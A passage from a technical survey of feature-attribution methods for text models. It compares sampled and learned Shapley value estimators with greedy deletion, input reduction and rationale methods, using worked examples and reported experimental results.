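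Chen, Song and colleagues tested their methods on neural classifiers from 2018, with a limit of four scores per word. They masked the highest-ranked words and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews with a convolutional network, and C-Shapley did best by a wide margin on Yahoo questions and answers with a recurrent network. This is evidence that the rankings are useful when only a few scores per word are available. It doesn't show that the values are close to exact Shapley values, because the test measures only the drop in log-odds and doesn't compare the values with exact ones.

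### How much the ranking changes between runs

Yang and colleagues measured sampling noise by explaining a BERT-base classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 500 texts from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated every explanation with five random seeds, the numbers that determine which samples a program draws. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and counted how many of the top five tokens two runs had in common.

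| Estimator | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top five | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
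| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

With the 200 samples that researchers commonly use, two explanations of the same Yelp prediction shared about one of their top five tokens. An auditor who compared one of these explanations with a greedy ranking could easily mistake sampling noise for a disagreement between the methods.

One order in permutation sampling requires a score for almost every token, while one KernelSHAP sample requires a single score. Permutation sampling looks far more stable when 25 orders are compared with 25 KernelSHAP samples, but it uses many more scores. The closest match in running time is KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, which took less time than permutation sampling and shared more of the top five on both datasets. Permutation sampling had the higher correlation over the whole ranking on Yelp, and the two were about equal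 on MNLI.

Estimates were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can change a text's label, so an estimate depends on whether the sample happened to include them. They also found that rankings can be unstable even when the average error in the values is small. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs of KernelSHAP with 25 samples rounded to 0.00, but the rankings from those runs were almost unrelated. If most values are close to zero, tiny differences can reorder them.

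### A trained estimator

To avoid sampling for each new text, Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values of all the tokens in one pass. They used estimates from permutation sampling with 25 orders as its training targets. The trained model took under 50 milliseconds per text and always gave the same values for the same text.

The estimator's accuracy was moderate. Its correlation with the permutation estimates was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI. For KernelSHAP, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.35 with 200 samples, and 0.70 and 0.74 with 8,000. The permutation estimates served as the reference because exact values were infeasible to compute for such texts. Some of the randomness also moves into training. When the researchers retrained the estimator on the same data with different seeds, its rankings correlated at 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI.

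Producing the training data also takes a lot of computing time. About 5,000 explained reviews were enough for good performance on Yelp, but at 184 seconds each they would take more than ten days on one processor. The method therefore suits someone who needs many explanations of one model. For a single disputed text, the predicted values can serve as a starting point for sampling. With two sampled orders added, the correlation on Yelp reached 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. With five orders, the difference was smaller, at 0.71 compared with 0.69.

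### Long prompts and generated answers

Shapley values are harder to compute for language models because prompts can contain thousands of tokens and each score may require generating a new answer. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems for question answering over long documents. It treats each input token as a voter for possible answers. A token gets credit when adding it raises an answer's probability, and a fall counts as zero. This lets the method find candidate answers during sampling instead of listing them in advance, but a word that lowers an answer's probability can no longer get a negative value, and the values need not sum to the difference between the scores for the full and empty prompts.

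One method scores whole documents first, then the sentences in documents above a threshold, then the words in the highest-scoring sentences. For T5-XXL, a Google language model, with ten documents and 100 sampled orders, this reduced the time per question from 20.3 hours to 1.96 at the fastest setting. Adding speculative decoding reduced it to 1.10 hours. This technique takes an answer the model gave for an earlier reduced prompt, checks in one pass whether the model would give it again, and generates a new answer only if it wouldn't. Speculative decoding doesn't change the answers. Most of the saving, however, comes from leaving words out of the calculation, and this can change the ranking because a word in a rejected document never gets a score.

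TokenSHAP (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) estimates the Shapley values of individual prompt tokens by random sampling. Naudot and colleagues object that sampling makes the results unstable, and that Goldshmidt and Horovicz didn't explicitly analyse how it affects the Shapley axioms.

Despite the similar name, *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for a vote among stored tokens, without rerunning the language model on shortened text. It stores each token of the source documents with a vector for the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the response so far and lets the matching tokens vote on what comes next. The score is 1 if the vote produces the response token and 0 otherwise. An efficient algorithm gives exact Shapley values for this kind of vote without sampling, but the language model may have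 used the documents in another way.

On QuoteSum, where people marked the passage behind each key word, TokenShapley chose the right passage 92.5 per cent of the time for Llama-3 responses, compared with 83.9 per cent for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. Xiao and colleagues also removed the top-ranked sentences from news articles and measured how far the log-probability of Llama-3's summary fell. Removing the sentences TokenShapley ranked highest lowered it by 1.01. For ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of actual removals, the drop was 0.88 with 8 samples and 1.38 with 64. TokenShapley is a strong option for finding a supporting passage, but a method that observes removals does better on the removal test if it has enough samples.

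### The axioms when responses are random

Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms survive when a language model samples its responses. They left out additivity because they never combine scores.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new response for each use of a set | Fails | Holds conditionally | Holds conditionally |
| Shapley, one stored response per set | Holds | Holds | Holds |
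| Sliding window | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Leave-one-out | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The sliding window violates symmetry even without randomness. In "great, superb, funny" with a window of two words, "great" gets 5 and "superb" gets 2.5, although they play the same role in v. "Superb" appears in two windows, and "great" is always present in one of them.

If the program generates new responses each time it scores a set of words, the null player axiom guarantees a word a value of zero only if the observed score never changes when the program adds the word to a set. Random variation makes that unlikely, even for a word that doesn't affect how the model responds. Storing and reusing the responses doesn't solve this problem, because the responses with and without the word are still separate random draws. The axioms then hold for the stored scores, but an irrelevant word can still have a non-zero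 value.

Averaging several responses for each set reduces the noise and brings the values closer to those for the model's expected score. Efficiency still fails if the program draws a new batch every time a set appears. Naudot and colleagues add that storing responses can make the model look less random to the reader than it is in use. Their experiments covered one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and prompts that listed between four and ten symptoms. Values from stored responses agreed most consistently with values from new responses, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated more. The reference values were themselves random, so this measures agreement between methods more than accuracy.

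### Attribution inside a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. It would conveniently explain the answer if the model relied on every step, and Shapley values offer a way to test whether it does. In the Alignment Forum post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, Leo Gao (2023) removed numbers by replacing them with underscores and calculated an attribution for every pair of tokens, which measures how much the earlier token contributes to the later one. An earlier experiment in the post instead changed numbers by plus or minus 3.

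Gao reports that models sometimes seem to ignore parts of their chain of thought, and that larger models appear to do so more often, though this comparison covers models from 2023 or earlier. Gao concludes that a naively optimistic view of chain of thought as an explanation is wrong, but doesn't consider the experiments strong evidence of a problem that would be hard to fix. A low Shapley value can also mean only that a number appears twice in the reasoning and the copies share the credit.

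The orders in the Shapley formula determine only which words are present in each comparison. The words that remain keep their places in the text, and underscores replace the missing ones. One reader objected that Shapley values assume words can join in any order, while order matters to a language model. This objection would be stronger if the removal rule deleted words and moved the rest to close the gaps.

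The amount of computation also rises quickly for longer reasoning, since a chain with 30 removable parts has more than a billion subsets. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues describe a method called AttriCoT in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and the number of passes it needs through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. It does this by estimating the parameters of a causal model of the reasoning, so its scores aren't estimates of the Shapley average over all subsets.

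## Ranking words by greedy deletion

For a 20-word text, an exact Shapley calculation scores more than a million versions of the text, while greedy deletion scores 211, including the full text. Greedy deletion scores fewer because it never reconsiders a removal, so a poor early choice affects the rest of the ranking. It draws no random samples, so it gives the same ranking on every run if the model is deterministic and ties are broken by a fixed rule.

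### The two algorithms

Largest-drop-first works as follows:

1. Score the full text.
2. For each remaining word, score the text without that word, then put the word back.
3. Permanently delete the word whose removal gave the lowest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no words remain.
5. Rank the words in order of deletion, with the first word deleted at the top.

Smallest-drop-first makes the opposite choice in each round:

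1. Score the full text.
2. For each remaining word, score the text without that word, then put the word back.
3. Permanently delete the word whose removal gave the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no words remain.
5. Rank the words in reverse order of deletion, with the last word deleted at the top.

Both algorithms score n texts in the first round, n − 1 in the second, and so on down to 1. Excluding the score of the full text, the total is n(n+1)/2 scores, or 210 for 20 words and 5,050 for 100. Each round depends on the previous deletion, so the rounds must run in sequence, but a graphics processor can score all the texts within a round as one batch. An analyst who wants only the top five of 20 words can stop largest-drop-first after five rounds and 90 scores. Smallest-drop-first can't be shortened this way because it finds the top words last.

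Estimating Shapley values by permutation sampling with 25 orders takes about 25n scores for a text of n words. Greedy deletion takes more than that once the text has about 50 words.

### Sorting once by leave-one-out score

A faster method is to compute every word's leave-one-out score and sort the words by it. After scoring the full text, this takes n more scores, or 20 for a 20-word text. The first round of either greedy algorithm does the same calculation, so unless there is a tie, the word with the highest leave-one-out score also ranks first in largest-drop-first, and the word with the lowest ranks last in smallest-drop-first. The other ranks can differ because only the greedy algorithms rescore the remaining words after each deletion.

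In the review "great, superb, funny", deleting the two words with the lowest leave-one-out scores removes both "great" and "superb", and the review's score falls from 14 to 4. Smallest-drop-first rescores the remaining words after the first deletion, so it removes "funny" second and keeps either "great" or "superb", which leaves the review's score at 10.

### How a tie separates identical words

The full calculation for the review takes six scores in each direction:

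| Direction | Words left | Score after removing each word | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-drop-first | great, superb, funny | great 14, superb 14, funny 10 | funny |
| Largest-drop-first | great, superb | great 10, superb 10 | great (tie) |
| Largest-drop-first | superb | superb 0 | superb |
| Smallest-drop-first | great, superb, funny | great 14, superb 14, funny 10 | great (tie) |
| Smallest-drop-first | superb, funny | superb 4, funny 10 | funny |
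| Smallest-drop-first | superb | superb 0 | superb |

Only smallest-drop-first separates "great" and "superb", because it has to break the tie between them in the first round, and deleting one makes the other essential. Largest-drop-first reaches the tie after deleting "funny", so the two words get neighbouring ranks whichever it deletes first.

Programs often break ties by position in the text, so a ranking can depend on which of two synonyms the reviewer wrote first. Exact ties are rare with a neural model, but a tiny difference has the same effect. If removing "great" left 14.00 points and removing "superb" left 13.99, "great" would rank last and "superb" first because of a hundredth of a point. An analyst can check for this by making the other choice at a near-tie and rerunning the deletion from there. If the two words swap places, their order in the ranking is not a reason to prefer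 one to the other.

### Orders that greedy deletion misses

Largest-drop-first doesn't always find the order with the highest comprehensiveness. It reaches 5.5 on the review, while deleting "great" and "superb" first gives 6.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial orders after each round instead of one. With room for two, and with partial orders compared by the sum of their drops so far, the search on the review goes like this:

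1. Deleting "funny" causes a drop of 4, and deleting either other word causes none. The search keeps "funny" and one of the tied words, say "great".
2. It extends both. "Great, superb" now has a total of 0 + 10 = 10, and "funny, great" has 4 + 4 = 8. It keeps these two.
3. The last deletion adds 14 to each total. "Great, superb, funny" wins with 24, an average of 6.

Keeping b partial orders takes at most b times as much computation as plain greedy deletion, and it doesn't guarantee finding the best order. Suppose the search keeps two partial orders and the review also contains "clever", worth another 4 points. "Funny" and "clever" would then take both places in the first round, and the search would reach a comprehensiveness of at most 8.0, while deleting "great" and "superb" first gives 8.4. Keeping three partial orders would be enough to find that better order. Zhou and Shah build an explanation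 method on this kind of search.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a condition under which one ranking contains the best set of features at every size. The best set of size n is the n features that give the highest score when the model receives only those features. The condition holds when each best set lies inside the next larger one. A single ranking can then produce all of them by adding one feature at a time, and it has the largest possible area under the insertion curve. Møller and colleagues call this condition monotonicity, though "nesting" describes it more directly.

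The same argument works for deletion if the most damaging set of each size replaces the best set to keep. In the review, the most damaging single deletion is "funny", which leaves 10 points, and the most damaging pair is "great" and "superb", which leaves 4. Because that pair doesn't include "funny", no deletion order can be the most damaging after both one deletion and two.

The review satisfies the nesting condition for keeping words, because "superb" is a best single word to keep and "superb, funny" is a best pair. Smallest-drop-first therefore reaches the lowest possible sufficiency on this review, even though largest-drop-first misses the highest possible comprehensiveness.

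If the sets are nested and there are no ties, greedy deletion in the matching direction always finds the best order. Largest-drop-first removes the most damaging word first. The most damaging pair contains that word, so the most damaging second removal completes the pair, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. An additive model meets the nesting condition because each word adds a fixed number of points, so the best n words are the n with the most points.

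Møller and colleagues call the condition arguably unrealistic for many real models. They also argue that anyone who presents a single importance map implicitly assumes it, since otherwise each set size would need its own map. This applies equally to Shapley and greedy rankings if people read them as lists of the best sets of every size.

Their own method avoids step-by-step choices by training a network to produce rankings with a large area under the insertion curve. They tested it on four image classifiers with 1,000 photographs, but not on text. They measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. The method had the highest average faithfulness of the nine compared, although it came fifth on one classifier.

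### Input reduction and its leftovers

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known warning about smallest-drop-first deletion in text models. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model keeps its original prediction. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated all the leave-one-out scores in each round from one gradient calculation, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding. They report that this selected the same words as scoring every deletion.

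In one test on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. A smallest-drop-first ranking of the question would put "did" at or near the top.

To find the shortest questions that preserved an answer, Feng and colleagues added a beam search with room for five candidates. They applied it to SQuAD, to the second sentence of each SNLI pair, and to VQA, a dataset of questions about images. The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples from each task, all of which the model had answered correctly:

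| Task | Human accuracy, original text | Human accuracy, reduced text | Preferred to a random reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers, and the other figures are percentages. The last column shows how people chose between the reduced text and one of the same length with randomly chosen words. Their choices were close to even on most tasks, so the remaining words looked almost arbitrary to them.

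In another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", input reduction removed "Broncos" first. The passage described where two teams had practised, so a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence nevertheless stayed near 0.9 until the last step. Feng and colleagues regard this as a fault in the model, which should have been less confident on the reduced texts. A leave-one-out score would also have revealed the fault by giving "Broncos" a low value, but deletion can find similar faults that appear only after several words have been removed.

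A word's importance could also change sharply between rounds. In a question about which company won free advertising in a contest, "advertisement" was the most important word in the second round and the least important in the third, after only one other word was removed. Sorting the words by importance only once would have kept "advertisement" near the top.

Feng and colleagues made the reduced texts more sensible by continuing to train the models on normal examples while also rewarding uncertainty on reduced ones. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, human accuracy on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. After this training, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly reduced texts of the same lengths didn't have this effect.

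These models date from 2018 or earlier, and the passage or image stayed intact, so a model may have needed very little of the question to answer it. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the reduced text is the whole input. The words that survive longest can therefore be enough to preserve a prediction without being the words a reader, or even the model, would need to understand the full text.

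### Several sets that are each enough

Smallest-drop-first can also show that a text contains more evidence than a decision requires. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use it to find sufficient input subsets, which are small groups of words that preserve a decision on their own. Their procedure is:

1. Set a threshold that the score must reach for the decision to stand.
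2. Run smallest-drop-first until no words remain.
3. Starting from an empty text, restore the words in reverse order of deletion until the score reaches the threshold. The restored words form one subset.
4. Remove that subset from the original text and repeat the procedure on the other words, until they can no longer reach the threshold.

Step 2 continues to the end because the score can fall below the threshold and then recover. On one image of a handwritten digit, stopping the first time this happened would have produced a much larger subset. The method guarantees that removing any one word from a subset lowers the score below the threshold, but a smaller subset may exist elsewhere in the text. Finding k subsets requires computing on the order of k × n² scores.

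This procedure can fix the problems that ties cause. For "great, superb, funny" with a threshold of 10, the first pass keeps "superb" until last, and "superb" alone meets the threshold. The second pass runs on "great, funny" and finds that "great" alone also meets it. "Funny" scores only 4, so the procedure stops with two one-word subsets. The tie affects only which subset the procedure finds first.

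The result depends on the threshold, though. At a threshold of 14, the first subset is "superb, funny", and "great" can't reach 14 alone. The procedure therefore returns only one subset, and the tie again leaves "great" out of the explanation.

Carter and colleagues prefer deletion to adding words to an empty set because deletion always scores the remaining words together. In the review made of "fun", "must" and "see", for example, "must" and "see" raise the log-odds only as a pair. An algorithm that adds the best word at each step starts with "fun" and needs all three words to reach 5 points, whereas smallest-drop-first deletes "fun" and keeps "must see".

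Deletion can also do worse than adding words one at a time. Suppose a model gives 10 points to any text that contains "excellent", or both "must" and "see". Removing any single word from "excellent, must see" leaves the score unchanged, so deletion may break the tie by removing "excellent" and end up keeping two words where one would be enough. Adding words would pick "excellent" first, because it is the only word that scores 10 points by itself.

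Carter and colleagues tested their method on beer reviews with a recurrent network that predicted the reviewer's aroma rating. They compared it with leave-one-out scores, LIME and integrated gradients, each used to rank the words once. Integrated gradients sums the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input. Sets of the same size from these rankings often fell well short of the threshold, and reaching it took many more words. This supports rescoring after each removal for anyone who wants a short sufficient set, but the test measures the same property that the method searches for.

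The subsets also differed between models. The convolutional network often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the recurrent network used more combinations of words. A subset that was enough for one network usually wasn't enough for the other, even though the two networks predicted about equally well.

### Building up from an empty text

Adding words is more practical than deleting them when the text is long and few of its words are useful, because the model then scores only short texts. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to explain why a language model predicted a particular next word. It looks for the smallest part of the preceding text, called a rationale, from which the model would still make the same prediction. Finding the smallest rationale exactly is NP-hard, so the method starts with no words,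 repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the prediction, and stops when the prediction becomes the model's first choice.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court case from a rationale of four words: "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". If a rationale has m words and the preceding text has t, the amount of computation on a transformer grows with m³t, which is small when m is small.

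In its first rounds, the method scores texts of only one or two words, so it depends on the model making sensible predictions from fragments. An unmodified GPT-2 given only the word "the", at any position except the first, predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained their models further on texts with random words missing.

They checked the greedy choices against an exhaustive search on 40 examples. Greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones, while those from methods that sorted the words once by gradients or attention weights were 2.6 to 7.4 times as long. In a larger set of prompts that each contained an irrelevant sentence, 43 per cent of the greedy rationales used no words from that sentence, compared with 13 per cent for the best alternative method.

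In a comparison with people, one annotator ranked the words of a story by how well they predicted its last word, and another saw those words one at a time until they guessed the last word. Across 107 such passages, greedy rationales overlapped most with the human ones, with an F1 score of 0.35 compared with 0.28 for the best attention method. When only the first five words were compared, that attention method was closer to the human choices. The greedy method scored higher overall because it reached the prediction with an average of 18 words instead of 49.

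### Pruning a chain of thought

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) apply smallest-drop-first deletion to chains of thought. Their method, greedy pruning, deletes one token at a time until a chosen fraction of the reasoning remains. A model called the pruner scores the shortened versions, and it is usually the same model that wrote the reasoning.

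They compare two scores. If K is the set of reasoning tokens still present:

answer-only score = log P(answer | question, K)

joint score = log P(K and answer | question)

The answer-only score measures whether the remaining reasoning still leads to the answer. The joint score also measures how probable the remaining reasoning is as text. Deleting an unlikely token removes its low log-probability from the joint score, which favors deleting the token even if the answer depends on it. The two scores can therefore produce different rankings of the same tokens.

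#### Training smaller models on the result

If pruning keeps the important tokens, a weaker model should learn more from greedily pruned reasoning than from reasoning shortened in other ways. Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as teachers and the weaker Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as students. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and the harder MATH and MMLU-Pro. All the students learned from the same original reasoning, shortened to the same lengths.

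The alternatives were random deletion and three rankings fixed in advance. One kept the tokens that received the most attention from later tokens, another kept the least predictable tokens, and the third, TokenSkip, used a classifier trained on labels from GPT-4. Students trained on greedily pruned reasoning were the most accurate at matched lengths on all three datasets. Using the answer-only score lowered student accuracy, and pruning with the weaker Llama-2-7B lowered it further.

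This evidence about importance is indirect, because it measures how useful the remaining text is for training another model. The joint score may help partly because it leaves more natural text to learn from.

Across 1,000 GSM8K solutions, greedy deletion fairly consistently kept numbers and symbols longest and removed pronouns and other references early. The difference was smaller with the answer-only score. A language model assigned the tokens to categories, and a second run gave the same labels to more than 90 per cent of tokens on average.

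#### Rankings that go out of date

Singh and Hakkani-Tür also tested whether one early ranking could replace repeated rescoring. They kept the leave-one-out ranking from the complete reasoning fixed and measured how many of the tokens removed at each later stage this ranking would have selected. They compared it with a ranking updated just before each stage, when the reasoning was longer by a tenth of its original length.

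The updated rankings predicted the removals better at every stage, with the largest gap around the middle of the process. Some advantage is inevitable, because an updated ranking is only used to predict the next few removals. Even so, the result confirms that a token's importance changes as others are removed, in long reasoning as well as in the three-word review. It doesn't show that the later removals were better choices, because the test counts the removals made by greedy pruning as the correct answers.

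It may be possible to predict these decisions with less compute. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network on 200 GSM8K examples to estimate the score after each deletion from the attention that the deleted token had received from later tokens. On 1,000 new examples, its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the true scores. The model's attention therefore contains much of the information that pruning uses, though a correlation doesn't establish that attention determines which tokens matter.

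#### Costs and limits

Shortening a 250-token solution by 30 per cent requires scoring almost 16,000 candidate texts. Processing about 8,000 solutions, averaging 250 tokens each, took roughly 20 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. To reduce the computation, Singh and Hakkani-Tür suggest reusing calculations for the shared beginnings of candidate texts, deleting several tokens per round, or replacing some scores with the attention-based estimates. They consider the method practical for reasoning of up to about 500 tokens.

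The pruned text also becomes harder to read. When solutions were cut by 30 per cent, a language model used as a judge rated 96 per cent of them as having minor surface damage, such as missing punctuation or function words. It rated the essential quantities and equations as intact in 94.5 per cent of solutions and slightly incomplete in the rest.

The tests used only reasoning that led to a correct answer and models with at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to faulty reasoning or to much larger models. Singh and Hakkani-Tür acknowledge that greedy pruning doesn't guarantee the best set of tokens, and they leave beam search to future work. A rank measures how sensitive the score is to a deletion, and they don't present it as a causal explanation of what happens inside the model.

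The paper cites Leo Gao's Shapley analysis of chains of thought as related work but doesn't compute Shapley values. Its experiments therefore can't show whether a Shapley ranking of the same reasoning would keep different tokens, or whether students would learn more from those tokens.

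## Why the rankings diverge

In its first round, greedy deletion compares leave-one-out scores. These scores and Shapley values are both sums of dividends, the parts of the value function v that appear only when all the words of a set are present, but they count the dividends differently. Each deletion also changes which dividends remain. Apart from ties and sampling noise, these two facts explain every disagreement between Shapley and greedy rankings for the same v.

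### Whole dividends and shared dividends

Removing a word from the full text loses every dividend whose set contains that word and leaves the others unchanged. Therefore:

leave-one-out score of i = the sum, over every set T that contains i, of d(T)

The Shapley value adds up the same dividends but divides each one by the number of words that share it.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains this with a face-recognition network in which part of the output requires the eye, nose and mouth together. Masking any one of the three removes that whole part, so leave-one-out scoring credits each of them with all of it, while the Shapley value credits each with a third. The paper describes fourteen attribution methods as ways of dividing effects among inputs, and concludes that the essential difference between them is the proportion of each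 effect they assign to each input.

Both sums count a word's own dividend equally. Compared with the Shapley value, the leave-one-out score includes an extra half of the dividend for each pair containing the word, an extra two-thirds for each set of three, and almost the whole dividend for a large set. This extra amount raises the leave-one-out score above the Shapley value if the dividend is positive, as with complementary words, and lowers it below the Shapley value if the dividend is negative, as with two redundant words.

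Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, add a third measure to this comparison, the effect of a word on an empty text. This measure ignores shared dividends completely. For the review "great, superb, funny", where "great" and "superb" share a dividend of −10, the three measures are:

| Word | Added to an empty text | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
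|---|---|---|---|
| great | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| superb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| funny | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The three measures can even have different signs. Fumagalli and colleagues used a sentiment model trained on film reviews to score the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On its own, "but" lowered the score, yet its Shapley value and leave-one-out score were both positive because it had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable". This fits English usage, where "but" often reverses an earlier criticism.

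### What each deletion cancels

Let R be the set of words left after some deletions. The drop from removing word i next is the sum of d(T) over only those sets T inside R that contain i. Each deletion therefore removes the dividends of all sets that contain the deleted word, which changes the scores of the other words in those sets.

A longer review, "great, superb, excellent, funny", shows several cancellations in a row. Suppose that any of the first three words earns the same 10 points, and "funny" earns 4 more. Each synonym has a dividend of 10, each pair of synonyms has −10, and the three together have +10. The drop from removing "great" then depends on what else is left:

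| Words left | Dividends that contain "great" | Drop from removing "great" |
|---|---|---|
| great, superb, excellent, funny | 10 − 10 − 10 + 10 | 0 |
| great, superb, funny | 10 − 10 | 0 |
| great, funny | 10 | 10 |

Smallest-drop-first deletes two of the synonyms without lowering the score, then deletes "funny", so the remaining synonym ranks first. Largest-drop-first deletes "funny" in the first round and so ranks it first. The Shapley ranking also has "funny" first, because the Shapley value of each synonym is 10 − 5 − 5 + 3.3 = 3.3. In the shorter review, which had only two synonyms, the Shapley ranking had "funny" last. Repeating the same evidence can therefore bring the Shapley ranking closer to one greedy ranking and further from the other.

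### One context or all of them

Rankings depend on comparisons between words, and a formula for the difference between two Shapley values makes these comparisons explicit:

φ(i) − φ(j) = the sum, over every set S that excludes both words, of |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × [ v(S with i) − v(S with j) ]

Each bracket compares the two words in one context S, the set of other words present. The weights sum to 1, so the Shapley ranking depends on the weighted average of these comparisons over all contexts. A round of greedy deletion uses only the bracket where S contains all the other words still in the text.

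In the three-word review, "great" adds 6 more points than "funny" when "superb" is absent and 4 fewer when "superb" is present. These differences average +1, which is the difference between their Shapley values of 5 and 4. Largest-drop-first compares the two words in the first round, when "superb" is present, so it ranks "funny" higher.

If one word beats another in every context, all the methods rank it higher. Every bracket in the formula is positive, so the stronger word has the higher Shapley value. While both words remain in the text, removing the stronger one leaves a lower score than removing the weaker one. Largest-drop-first therefore deletes the stronger word first, and smallest-drop-first deletes the weaker one first. A Shapley ranking and a greedy ranking can disagree about two words only if the stronger word in some contexts is the weaker one in others, or if the disagreement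 comes from a tie.

The rankings can disagree only if the text has at least three words. With two words, there is only one context, the empty one, so all the rankings agree however strongly the words interact.

### When all the rankings agree

The simplest case in which the rankings agree is when the value function is additive, meaning that each word adds a fixed number of points to any text. Dividends for sets of two or more words are all zero, so a word's Shapley value and leave-one-out score both equal its fixed number. Deleting other words doesn't change that score, so both greedy directions give the Shapley ranking.

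Hama and colleagues extend part of this result to any strictly increasing function of an additive score. The main example is logistic regression, which adds the weights of the inputs to get log-odds and converts the total to a probability. The conversion creates dividends for sets of every size, but it doesn't change which of two totals is larger. If one word has a larger weight than another, adding it to any set of other words gives a higher output than adding the other word to the same set. Hama and colleagues use this fact to show that the Shapley order follows the weights, and the same argument applies to both greedy directions.

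Hama and colleagues also prove that the Shapley order gives the largest area under the insertion curve. Suppose that in some other order, a word comes just before one with a larger weight. Swapping the two raises one point of the curve and leaves the others unchanged. Repeating such swaps leads to the Shapley order. The proof also covers naive Bayes, an older type of text classifier that multiplies together a factor for each word.

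The sizes of the values can still differ greatly. Suppose that a logistic regression starts from log-odds of 0 and adds 3 for "moving", 2 for "touching" and 1 for "funny". In probability, the values are:

| Word | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.226 | 0.045 |
| touching | 0.176 | 0.016 |
| funny | 0.095 | 0.004 |

The leave-one-out scores are small because any two of the words already bring the probability above 0.95. The order is the same in both columns. In the earlier review made of "fun", "must" and "see", switching from log-odds to probability did change the Shapley order, but in that review "must" and "see" also interacted in log-odds.

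These results apply to v, which depends on the removal rule as well as the model. A logistic regression on word counts meets the condition if removal deletes the word. It may not if the model also has a separate weight for a phrase such as "not good", or if the removal rule replaces a missing word with a guess from the words around it. Neural text models are not guaranteed to meet the condition, because they can combine words in other ways.

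### A counterexample with one redundant pair

Hama and colleagues use three inputs to show that the Shapley order doesn't always give the largest insertion area. Their example can be restated with the same three words, this time scored in points. "Moving" has a dividend of 3, "touching" 2 and "funny" 1. "Moving" and "touching" also share a dividend of −1.5 because they partly repeat each other. The Shapley values are 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 for "moving", 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 for "touching", and 1 for "funny".

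Adding the words in the Shapley order gives scores of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. Adding "funny" before "touching" gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. The second order is better because it delays "touching", which repeats something already in the text.

The general formula shows why the two calculations weigh the redundancy differently. If the empty text scores zero, the sum of the scores along an insertion curve is:

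insertion sum = the sum, over every set T, of (n + 1 − position of the last word of T to arrive) × d(T)

In the Shapley order, "touching" comes second and completes the pair, so the −1.5 counts twice. Swapping "touching" with "funny", which comes third, gains 1.5 points because the −1.5 then counts only once. The swap also loses 1 point, because "touching" has the larger dividend of its own and now comes later, so the net gain is 0.5. The Shapley value of "touching" includes only half of the −1.5, which isn't enough to move it below "funny". The same reversal happens for any shared dividend between −2 and −1.

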